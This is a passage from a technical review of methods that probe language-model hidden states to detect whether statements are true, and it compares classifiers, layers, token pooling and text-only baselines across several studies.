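Those datasets included negated sentences because of an earlier result. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA-30B, a 60-layer model, and added a seventh dataset about capital cities. Their probes did about as well on held-out topics as the original probes. They then negated sentences from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested probes trained only on the other topics.

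| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |

About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing would score 50%, and five of the six results are below that. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's label, so if it left the probe's predictions unchanged, 82% accuracy on the facts would become about 18% on their negations. The measured accuracy is 37% to 41%, so the word does affect the probe's scores, but usually too little to reverse its predictions. Accuracy stayed below 63% even when the training data included the affirmative originals and negated sentences from the other topic.

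Contrast-consistent search failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of a sentence and its negation, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the evaluation uses whichever of the two readings of the output is more accurate. Yet the training loss was close to zero. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. These outputs give a low loss but indicate only whether the sentence contains a negation.

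Subtracting each group's average is meant to prevent this, but it did not help, and neither did dividing by the standard deviations. That rescaling leaves other differences between the groups, such as which components vary together. The probe in the reported results had a hidden layer of 100 units, which may have let it use those differences.

### One direction for truth and one for truth combined with polarity

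Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional plane rather than along one line. One direction, t_G, separates true from false in all statements. The other, t_P, separates them in one sense for affirmative statements and in the opposite sense for negated ones. Whether a statement is affirmative or negated is its polarity. A hidden state is then approximately

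h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is an average hidden state, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Among affirmative statements, moving from false to true means moving along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, it means moving along t_G − t_P.

Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2 respectively. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P, so it gives the coordinate along t_P twice the weight of the coordinate along t_G.

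| Statement | Label | Coordinates (t_G, t_P) | Score of the affirmative-trained probe | Score along t_G alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. In general, the score gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore ranks negated ones backwards if t_P is longer than t_G, does no better than chance if the lengths are equal, and ranks them correctly but with a smaller margin if t_P is shorter.

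Marks and Tegmark had already seen all three patterns in Llama-2-13B. The directions that separated true from false in the plain and the negated city sentences were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned in later layers. The two-direction account therefore describes different layers by varying the length of t_P. Poulis and colleagues later confirmed that truth directions depend heavily on the layer.

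The t_P coordinate may represent how closely two names are associated rather than polarity itself. In the table it is positive for the two sentences that mention France and negative for the two that mention Australia, as it would be if it measured association. Marks and Tegmark suggested such a feature for their own data. It would also explain why training on statements together with their opposites helped. Close association indicates "true" in one half of the training data and "false" in the other, so relying on it doesn't help the probe.

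The directions t_G and t_P are easy to estimate from facts written in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes subtracting the average hidden state of the false affirmative statements from that of the true ones, then doing the same for the negated statements. The sum of the two differences points along t_G, and the first minus the second points along t_P.

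Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this account, called Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD). It learns t_G from simple labelled statements, both affirmative and negated. It also estimates a statement's polarity from the hidden state and combines that estimate with the statement's position along t_G. They reported 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements.

They then tested TTPD on 52 more realistic scenarios from earlier work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which the language model itself writes the statement after some introductory context. TTPD reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. Their conference slides give a slightly lower figure for TTPD, 93.8%. With only 52 scenarios, a single one changes the score by about two percentage points, so the difference between 94% and 95% means little, but the lead over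 logistic regression is large.

A single direction leaves some information unused. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared a full linear probe with an axis found without training a classifier, using the same hidden states from Qwen2.5-1.5B. On held-out pairs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and the axis had 0.938. With shuffled labels, the axis averaged 0.588, which is above 0.5 because the procedure picks the best layer each time.

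### Why two labels may be too few

These classifiers must label every statement true or false, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also allow "neither". They define a statement as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it above some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above some threshold, and neither if both fall short. A probe with a single axis treats less support for a statement as more support for its negation, so it cannot represent the third case.

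The city dataset contains 2,768 true sentences, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two similar datasets cover medical treatments and word definitions. Each dataset includes some negated sentences.

The sAwMIL classifier uses multiple-instance learning, a way to train on groups of items when only the groups have labels. Each group contains the hidden states of all the tokens in one sentence. Training a probe to separate true statements from everything else takes three stages.

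1. A support vector machine, which looks for the dividing plane with the widest margin, trains on whole sentences. The method assumes that a true sentence has at least one token carrying the "true" signal and that other sentences have none. The machine tries to put the most informative tokens of the true sentences on one side and all other tokens on the other.
2. The plane from the first stage gives every token in the true sentences a score. A token receives a positive label if it is among the highest-scoring share, a fraction set in advance, and if it belongs to the part of the sentence that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" qualifies, because the words before it are neither true nor false. All other tokens receive a negative label.
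3. An ordinary support vector machine trains on single tokens with these new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat the procedure for "false" and for "neither". They rescale the three resulting scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃ and convert them to probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

If the rescaled scores for true, false and neither are 2, 0 and 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

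Conformal prediction then replaces the single verdict with a set of labels. A simple version uses a calibration set of labelled statements that were not used in training. For each statement, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high number means a bad fit. With 99 calibration statements and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these numbers. For a new statement, the method calculates the same number for every possible label and keeps the labels whose number is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.80, it keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.20, and the statement in the example receives the set {true, neither}. A set of two labels indicates uncertainty. An empty set, which a lower cut-off can produce, means that the statement resembles none of the classes.

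The prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, but only on average and only for statements from the same source as the calibration data. A poor classifier can meet the same guarantee by returning large sets. "Correct" here means matching the dataset's label, so the guarantee does not show that the prediction set matches what the model has learned, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad aimed to measure.

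Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models. Common probes did not give a reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The study also found a separate signal for "neither", and found that the directions for truth and falsehood are not exact opposites. The design could produce some of that asymmetry, because the "true" probe has to separate true statements from both false and unfamiliar ones, and the "false" probe has to separate false statements from both true and unfamiliar ones. Both directions would then include a component for familiarity, so they would not be exact opposites even if true and false lay at two ends of one line.

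### Changing the definition of "true"

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examined where statements in a third category, "neither", lie relative to the boundary between true and false, using the same three subjects and 16 open models. It divided this category into two kinds. Synthetic sentences use invented names that cannot have appeared in any model's training data ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). Fictional sentences use names that probably did appear there ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean").

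They first trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from all others. They then changed the labels so that, for example, synthetic sentences also counted as true, and retrained the probe on the same hidden states. To measure how the boundary moved, they computed the cosine similarity between the old and new weights, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged, and the difference between the two constants, which shows how far the boundary shifted. They also counted the statements whose classification changed. If the first probe classifies 100 true statements as true and the second classifies only 60 of those as true, the other 40 are what they call epistemic retractions. Statements that only the second probe classifies as true are epistemic expansions.

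Relabelling synthetic sentences flipped up to 40% of verdicts, and the effect was largest for word definitions. Relabelling fictional sentences flipped at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on whether a model has encountered the subject matter than on the form of the sentence. However, the groups also differ in size.

| Subject | True sentences | Synthetic sentences | Fictional sentences |
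|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 1,752 | 700 |
| Medical treatments | 2,961 | 1,000 | 804 |
| Word definitions | 2,469 | 3,500 | 2,448 |

In word definitions, where the 40% occurred, the relabelled synthetic sentences outnumber the actually true ones, so most of the second probe's training examples labelled "true" contain invented words. The number of relabelled sentences is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because that dataset has almost as many fictional sentences as true ones, and relabelling the fictional ones flipped few verdicts. Wording is harder to rule out, because Dies and colleagues found that the frequencies of letter pairs in the names were nearly identical for true, false and synthetic sentences but different for fictional ones. The fictional sentences may therefore be easier to distinguish because their names are spelled differently, as well as because their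 content appeared in the models' training data.

### Limits of uniform sentences

Templates let researchers test one alternative explanation for a classifier's accuracy at a time. Negated sentences separate truth from probability, and held-out topics separate it from vocabulary. Other properties, such as being commonly believed, are much harder to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann attribute this to the need for indisputable labels, since sentences with such labels also tend to be widely accepted and easy to verify online. Adding more sentences of this kind would not separate these properties from truth.

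Templates also fix the position of the word that makes a statement true or false. In most of the city sentences it is the last word, which favours probes applied to the end of the sentence. sAwMIL searches among the tokens, but its second training stage still requires identifying which words complete the claim. This is easy in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" but much harder in a paragraph that makes several claims.

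Azaria and Mitchell's results changed somewhat when they moved from their templates to 245 statements written by OPT-6.7b. The best layer changed from 20 to 28, which they could not explain, and the AUROC at layer 28 was 0.76. SAPLMA classified about 70% of the statements as true, but the human judges marked only 48.6% as true. They suspected that the classifier was classifying any plausible statement as true, but they also noticed that the truth of these statements was less clear-cut. For example, all three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

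## Comparisons of layers, tokens and pooling

SAPLMA's accuracy on LLaMA2-7b fell from 83% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 32, with the same sentences and the same network. A gap that large can obscure the difference between two classifiers, so a comparison is informative only if it changes one choice at a time. Several recent studies make such comparisons of layers, tokens and methods of combining them.

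### Facts, counting and arithmetic at every layer

Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at each layer, on nine sets of statements that take different amounts of work to check.

| Task | What a reader must do to check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
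| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| F5 | Keep two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
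| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

False sums are off by 1 to 10, so they do not look absurd. All the probes use the final token, and the main results come from the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. Arithmetic took longer, and at layer 12 the probe for single operations still had an AUROC of only about 0.65. F4 and F5 also separated late, although they concern the same cities as F0. A model can check F3 as two separate facts, even though it looks like a counting task. Poulis and colleagues therefore lengthened the list one city at a time to find where real counting begins to matter. AUROC dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8 when the list reached three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

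What a probe learns also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that F0 probes from layers 4 to 10 rank negated sentences backwards because t_P, the polarity-dependent direction of Bürger and colleagues, is stronger there than the general truth direction t_G. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the hidden states and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

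These figures fit the earlier formula, in which the score gap on negated statements is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the shares of variance track the squared lengths, a probe trained on affirmative statements should fail completely at layer 7, perform at chance at layer 12 and succeed from the middle layers on, which is roughly what happened. Cross-validation on plain city sentences doesn't reveal this problem, because layers 7 and 20 get nearly the same score. Choosing a layer therefore requires some test statements that differ in form from the training set.

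Even at a late layer, probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for one trained on F4. A probe trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on three-operation sums, whereas one trained on single sums averaged 0.96 on the city facts F0 to F2, despite the change of subject. Poulis and colleagues found the same difficulty limit in all four Llama and Gemma models they tested.

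One explanation is that the model has not finished computing the count or sum by the final token, in which case no probe could find the label there. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so their results don't show whether the model lacked the answer or the linear probe failed to detect it. The harder statements are also longer, which may account for some of the decline.

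### Asking the model for a verdict

Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth directions from these prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from the bare statements in early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on the new prompts. The loss was sharp at particular layers for F0 and F1, and there was a consistent gap for F3 to F5. Different wordings of the instruction produced closely aligned directions.

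In control prompts, changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference. Dropping "Answer:" but keeping the question left the direction close to the original one. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence but keeping "Answer:" moved the direction less than a real instruction did and did not improve transfer. The full effect therefore needed both a request for a verdict and a place for the model to give it. At that position, the probe may be detecting the verdict the model is about to write.

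The instruction also improved some kinds of transfer. Probes trained on two-operation sums had transferred weakly to the city facts, but with an instruction they reached an average AUROC of 0.96. Performance on the hardest tasks remained poor even with an instruction. With "Is the following correct?", a probe trained and tested on three-operation sums had an AUROC of only 0.59.

### One layer or several

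The choice of layer matters less when the test items resemble the training items. Lee and colleagues measured this on prepared correct and incorrect answers, averaging over three models and three datasets.

| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One quarter of the way through the model | 0.910 |
| Halfway | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.934 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Best single layer for each model and dataset | 0.952 |
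| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| Average over the five best layers | 0.954 |

The five-layer version, LayerMix, averages the probes of the five layers that do best in cross-validation. It beats the best single layer by only 0.002. The benefit is mainly practical, since the builder doesn't have to rely on a single layer, and the extra work takes about 35 seconds.

Averaging helped much more in *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one probe per layer, froze the probes and varied only which ones they averaged. The average over all layers beat the single layer chosen on the training data in all 18 combinations of six models and three datasets of true and false statements. The gains in AUROC ranged from 0.006 to 0.052, and the mean rose from 0.875 to 0.897.

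The probes probably explain much of the difference. Each of Guo and colleagues' probes uses the output of a single attention head, which has 128 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Lee and colleagues use the whole hidden state of 4,096 numbers. When the probe at each layer is weaker, adding other layers can improve the prediction more.

The results of both studies support simple averaging over learned weights. With all the training data, weights from discriminant analysis changed Guo and colleagues' AUROC by at most 0.007 in either direction. With a sixteenth of the data, these weights did worse than the plain average by up to 0.092 in every combination, unless shrinkage stabilised the covariance estimate.

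### Last token, exact-answer token or all tokens

Probing the last token suits template sentences that end with the decisive word, but a model's own answer may continue for several sentences after that word. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues compared probes at different positions in such answers and found that errors were easiest to detect at the exact-answer tokens. Software must locate these tokens in the text before a probe can use them.

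In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) tested the same idea by setting the data from one part of the text to zero and retraining their detector, BEATRICE. It combines hidden states with token probabilities, attention patterns and measures of what each layer adds. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the answers, either from memory or with a supporting passage in the prompt. They trained the detector on questions that require combining several facts, and the last three columns show results on datasets not used in training.

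| Part removed | Multi-fact questions | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From memory:* nothing | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Question | 0.837 | 0.920 | 0.818 | 0.882 |
| Answer | 0.831 | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.842 |
| *With a passage:* nothing | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| Passage | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.925 |
| Question | 0.926 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Answer | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.884 | 0.903 |

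Liu and colleagues conclude that the signal concentrates in the answer, but their results support a weaker claim. Removing the answer lowered performance the most in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were PopQA and Natural Questions with a passage, where removing the question lowered it slightly more. The losses are also small. When the model answers from memory, removing the answer leaves little besides the question and some measures of attention between question and answer, yet AUROC on the multi-fact questions fell by only 0.008. Much of the score must come from information about the question, such as how hard it is for this model, and the answer tokens can carry that information too.

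In the same study, Liu and colleagues ran SAPLMA on the last token's hidden state and on the average of the tokens' hidden states. Averaging gave a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.042, with a mean of 0.857 compared with 0.834 for the last token. Their version of Orgad and colleagues' method, which uses the exact-answer token, reached 0.839. Choosing that token had little chance to help because the prompt asked for the final answer without explanation, so almost every token belonged to the answer.

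The exact form of pooling seems to matter little. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) summarised each component of the hidden state by its maximum over the answer's tokens, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the percentiles of its change from one layer to the next. Using the maximum alone changed AUROC by less than 0.01 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Keeping a rough record of token order added at most 0.004 to AUROC in the four combinations they tested, and made the input up to eight times larger.

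### How much of the hidden state the probe needs

Lee and colleagues also tested how complex a classifier has to be by taking the last token's representation at the best layer and varying what the classifier could use.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection on the mean difference alone | 0.834 |
| Mean difference plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Everything except the mean difference | 0.499 |
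| All components, logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| All components, regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| All components, neural network with 256 units | 0.952 |

The fall to 0.499 follows almost automatically from the procedure, so it does not prove that one direction holds the entire signal. Removing the mean difference from every hidden state makes the two class means equal, so the gap between the average scores (w·δ in the earlier example) is zero whatever the weights. If the two classes also have similar spreads, no linear probe can do better than guessing. When the mean difference is present, the other components still help the probe to reduce noise, as in that example.

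A nonlinear classifier trained after the removal would be a better test of whether anything else remains. The neural network in the table is indirect evidence that little remains, because it scored within 0.002 of logistic regression for every model and dataset. SAPLMA's larger network did worse than both, at 0.919. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduced *cross-layer attention probing*, which learns how to weight the layers for each input. This method also did worse than both, scoring 0.928 on the same hidden states, and was below LayerMix in all nine combinations.

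All of these results come from a paired-example design, and Lee and colleagues limit their claims to it. They also ran a small check on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to TruthfulQA questions. A probe on prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.943. The mean-difference direction computed from those prepared answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on the model's own answers, and it was almost perpendicular to the direction computed from the model's own answers. The check tested only that one direction, so it does not show how a regularised probe trained on the model's own answers would perform. Even so, the success of simple probes on prepared answers is weak evidence of how they would perform on free generation, the setting that cross-layer attention probing was designed for.

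### Classifiers that use many layers and tokens at once

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue that a hidden state at one layer mostly reflects which words are present, and that the changes between layers say more about the reasoning. For every token, they subtract each layer's hidden state from the next one:

d(t, l) = h(t, l+1) − h(t, l)

They feed these differences, in token order, to an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The items are multiple-choice questions, so the design resembles the paired-example one. They train on one dataset at a time and test on eight others.

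With Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM averaged 70.3% accuracy on unseen datasets across eight training sets, compared with 64.6% for a linear probe at the middle layer. The LSTM had the higher average for every training set, but almost 90% of the total gain came from two test sets: StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, and BoolQ, which has yes–no questions. Over the other 49 pairings of training and test set, the LSTM's average gain was 0.8 points, and the linear probe did better in 26. Oddly, the LSTM trained on science questions from ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%.

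Damirchi and colleagues also removed parts of the input, which helps show where the gain comes from. The table gives average accuracy on unseen datasets.

| Input and classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, linear probe | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Middle layer, all tokens, LSTM | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| All layers, final token, LSTM | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All layers and tokens, LSTM on changes | 79.3% | 76.3% |
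| All layers and tokens, LSTM on the hidden states themselves | 83.6% | 76.6% |

At a single layer, the LSTM did no better than the linear probe, so the improvement depends on having several layers. Using differences between layers instead of the hidden states themselves did not help in either column, but it did help when training on OpenBookQA, where the LSTM scored 76.8% with differences and 69.9% with hidden states. The evidence for using many layers is therefore stronger than the evidence for using the differences between them. When Lee and colleagues trained logistic regression on differences between neighbouring layers, the AUROC was only 0.810. The main comparison doesn't include an average of linear probes from several layers, so it doesn't show that an LSTM is necessary.

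Tests on answers that models wrote themselves are a fairer way to judge classifiers that use more layers and tokens. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' ACT-ViT treats the hidden states of all layers and tokens as a grid, shrinks the grid to a fixed size and classifies it with a network similar to those used for images. Sharma and colleagues ran it on answers from two models to four question-answering datasets, keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the train–test split. ACT-ViT averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for HARP, which uses only the final layer. When Sharma and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, ACT-ViT still led in three of four tests.

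HARP is a weak stand-in for single-layer probes because it uses the final layer, which is rarely the best one. Sharma and colleagues' own method, LOTUS, pools the tokens at nine middle layers, compresses the result to 896 numbers and classifies it with a random forest. It averaged 0.86 and beat ACT-ViT in six of the eight combinations. ACT-ViT won the other two, both on TriviaQA, which is by far the largest dataset with 99,600 answers per model. This suggests that a classifier with such a large input needs many labelled examples.

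Sharma and colleagues also report single-layer results for Qwen2.5-7B on TyDiQA, the smallest dataset, using only the maximum over tokens. The nine middle layers averaged 0.868, close to the full method's 0.879 and above ACT-ViT's 0.828. Even the embedding layer, which records only which tokens occur, reached 0.765.

### Which choices matter most

The differences below come from separate studies, so only large gaps between rows mean much.

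| Choice | Comparison | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Mean difference from prepared answers, applied to the model's own answers instead of a probe on prepared ones | 0.943 to 0.477 |
| Layer, when the form of the statement changes | Middle layers instead of layers 4–10, for a probe trained on plain facts and tested on negated ones | From near 0 to a high value |
| Layer, when the form stays the same | Best layer instead of one a quarter of the way through | +0.042 |
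| | Best layer instead of the middle one | +0.011 |
| Tokens | Average of the tokens instead of the last one | +0.008 to +0.042 |
| Regularisation | Strong instead of none | +0.024 |
| Other internal signals | BEATRICE's full set instead of hidden states alone | +0.003 to +0.020 |
| Number of layers | Five best layers instead of the best one | +0.002 |
| Classifier | Neural network instead of regularised logistic regression | At most 0.002 either way |

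The language model itself can matter more than most of these choices. In Lee and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, the best single layer gave an AUROC of 0.912 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.969 in Qwen2.5 32B. This gain of 0.057 is larger than any from pooling tokens or averaging layers. Only a change in the kind or form of the text had a greater effect, and in-domain scores do not predict that effect.

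## Comparisons with classifiers that see only text or output probabilities

A hidden state is a fixed function of the text and the model's weights, so a reader with enough knowledge could in principle match any probe from the text alone. Researchers can still measure how much less accurate a particular text-only classifier or output-based score is than the probe. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents anything about truth beyond what can be inferred from its words and output probabilities.

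### A model that always answered YES

The logic test by Villuri and colleagues, in which Qwen3-0.6B judged every conclusion valid, is the most carefully controlled comparison so far. The model replies with a single word, so the reply's length and style cannot reveal whether it is right. Each of the 600 invalid conclusions differs from a valid one by one edit, usually a reversed negation. Because a language model wrote these edits and might have left traces in the wording, the researchers also used fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all", to produce 503 false conclusions. Qwen answered YES to all 503 as well.

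The table shows how well different sources of information ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in the main set of 1,200.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's replies | 0.500 |
| Frozen text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
| Gap between the model's scores for YES and NO | 0.887 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.964 |

The two text baselines are fairly weak, because one only counts shared words and the other is a general-purpose encoder that was not fine-tuned for the task. A stricter control removes the premises from the model's input and trains a new probe on the resulting hidden states. Judging validity requires the premises, but this probe still reached 0.817 without them, compared with 0.962 with them. Much of the signal therefore comes from the conclusion, which may sound implausible after the edit. For false conclusions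 made by negation, the probe without premises reached 0.933.

The probe did use the premises when a conclusion's wording gave little indication of whether it was true. Some false conclusions swap the roles in a sentence, as in "the client calls the server" and "the server calls the client". On these, AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. There were only 46 such conclusions, but the difference is large.

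The information may still be available from text, since a probe on Phi-3.5-mini, given the same problems, did better than the probe on Qwen's own states.

### The misplaced threshold

As with P(True), the gap between the scores for YES and NO is a weighted sum of the final hidden state's components, with weights u. When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES if the gap is above zero. It can therefore fail because u points in an uninformative direction or because zero is the wrong threshold.

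Here the threshold was the main problem. The average gap was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so if the gaps were normally distributed, only about two in a million would produce a NO. The direction u was reasonably good. The means of the valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 within-class standard deviations apart along it, compared with 2.28 along the probe's direction. If both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the earlier formula gives an AUROC of Φ(1.72/√2) = 0.888 for a separation of 1.72, and the best possible accuracy for classes of equal size is Φ(1.72/2) = 80.5%. These are very close to the measured AUROC of 0.887 and the 81.0% accuracy the model reached with a better threshold.

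Villuri and colleagues tested a repair that changes only the threshold, from zero to an average of 2.93. Setting the threshold at the median gap worked equally well because half the conclusions were valid. The threshold also depended on the prompt. When fitted on one phrasing, it gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on another with a very different offset.

Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the average gap from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, while AUROC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original gap reaches that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

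In larger models, the probe had much less of an advantage over the output scores.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the YES–NO gap | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's free replies were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the scores directly avoids this problem, but a threshold cannot fix every failure. When the prompt used the letters A and B instead of meaningful answer words, the 4B model's gap had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options, so it ranked almost every pair backwards.

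A wrong threshold can explain why a model's answers are less accurate than a probe's, but not why one ranking is better than another. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) based an earlier claim about hidden knowledge on rankings. It ranked candidate answers to factual questions with a probe and with scores based on output probabilities, including P(True), and found a relative gap of 40% in the probe's favour. The relevant figure from the logic test is therefore the probe's lead in AUROC, which measures ranking. That lead was 0.076 for the smallest model and about 0.01 for the other two.

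The probe outperformed the output gap by more on a second task. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to check a statement about its final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone does not reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement had an AUROC of 0.500. For paths of two or three moves, the output gap had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. For four to six moves, the figures were only 0.538 and 0.581, which suggests that the small model mostly failed to compute the position. The short paths are better evidence that the model's representations contain information its output does not express, though 0.704 is modest.

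### When the answer's appearance reveals its correctness

A text-only classifier has more information to use when models generate text freely. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusions themselves and had two frontier language models judge the results. They then gave a classifier ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, its transfer AUROC was 0.947 under strict labels and 0.970 under lenient ones, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the hidden-state probes. Combining the two kinds of input did not help.

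This is because these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a classifier can recognise without knowing any logic. The result may not carry over to short factual answers, where "Hartford" and "New Haven" look equally complete. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted its data by output length and split it into quarters. A classifier on internal states beat an external judge in every quarter, with AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 against 0.894 to 0.968, so length does not explain its lead there.

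A flawed labeling rule can also create a signal that a probe learns to predict. In the logic experiment, a keyword rule counted 15.7% of the written conclusions as correct, but only 5.5% were correct under the judges' strict standard, so at least 65% of the conclusions it accepted were wrong by that standard. Keyword overlap depends on the length and wording of the answer, so a probe that tracks those properties can predict the label without detecting correctness. Under these labels, the surface features transferred with an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes with 0.856. A transfer test does not reveal the problem if the same rule labels both datasets.

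*The Illusion of Progress* showed the effect of answer length by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers. The facts stayed the same, but AUROC on the question set NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. The pattern was the same on two other datasets.

Errors in data preparation can be harder to notice. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examined a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. An early version of its test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut off each solution where the reference number first appeared, to hide the answer from the probe. But the correctness label used the same number, so the length of the remaining text depended on the label. Also, many of the answers marked wrong were solutions that the model could not finish within the limit of 224 new tokens. With that limit, 60.6% of answers counted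 as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that the software could read were correct.

### The PARALLAX audit

Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such problems on a larger scale. Their audit, PARALLAX, tests 22 detection methods on six datasets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. They say four of the datasets give the model prepared correct and false answers in the prompt. The other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, are meant to contain freely written answers. The audit's own probe, DRIFT, is a logistic regression on differences between the hidden states of four upper layers.

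| Dataset | Text similarity | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
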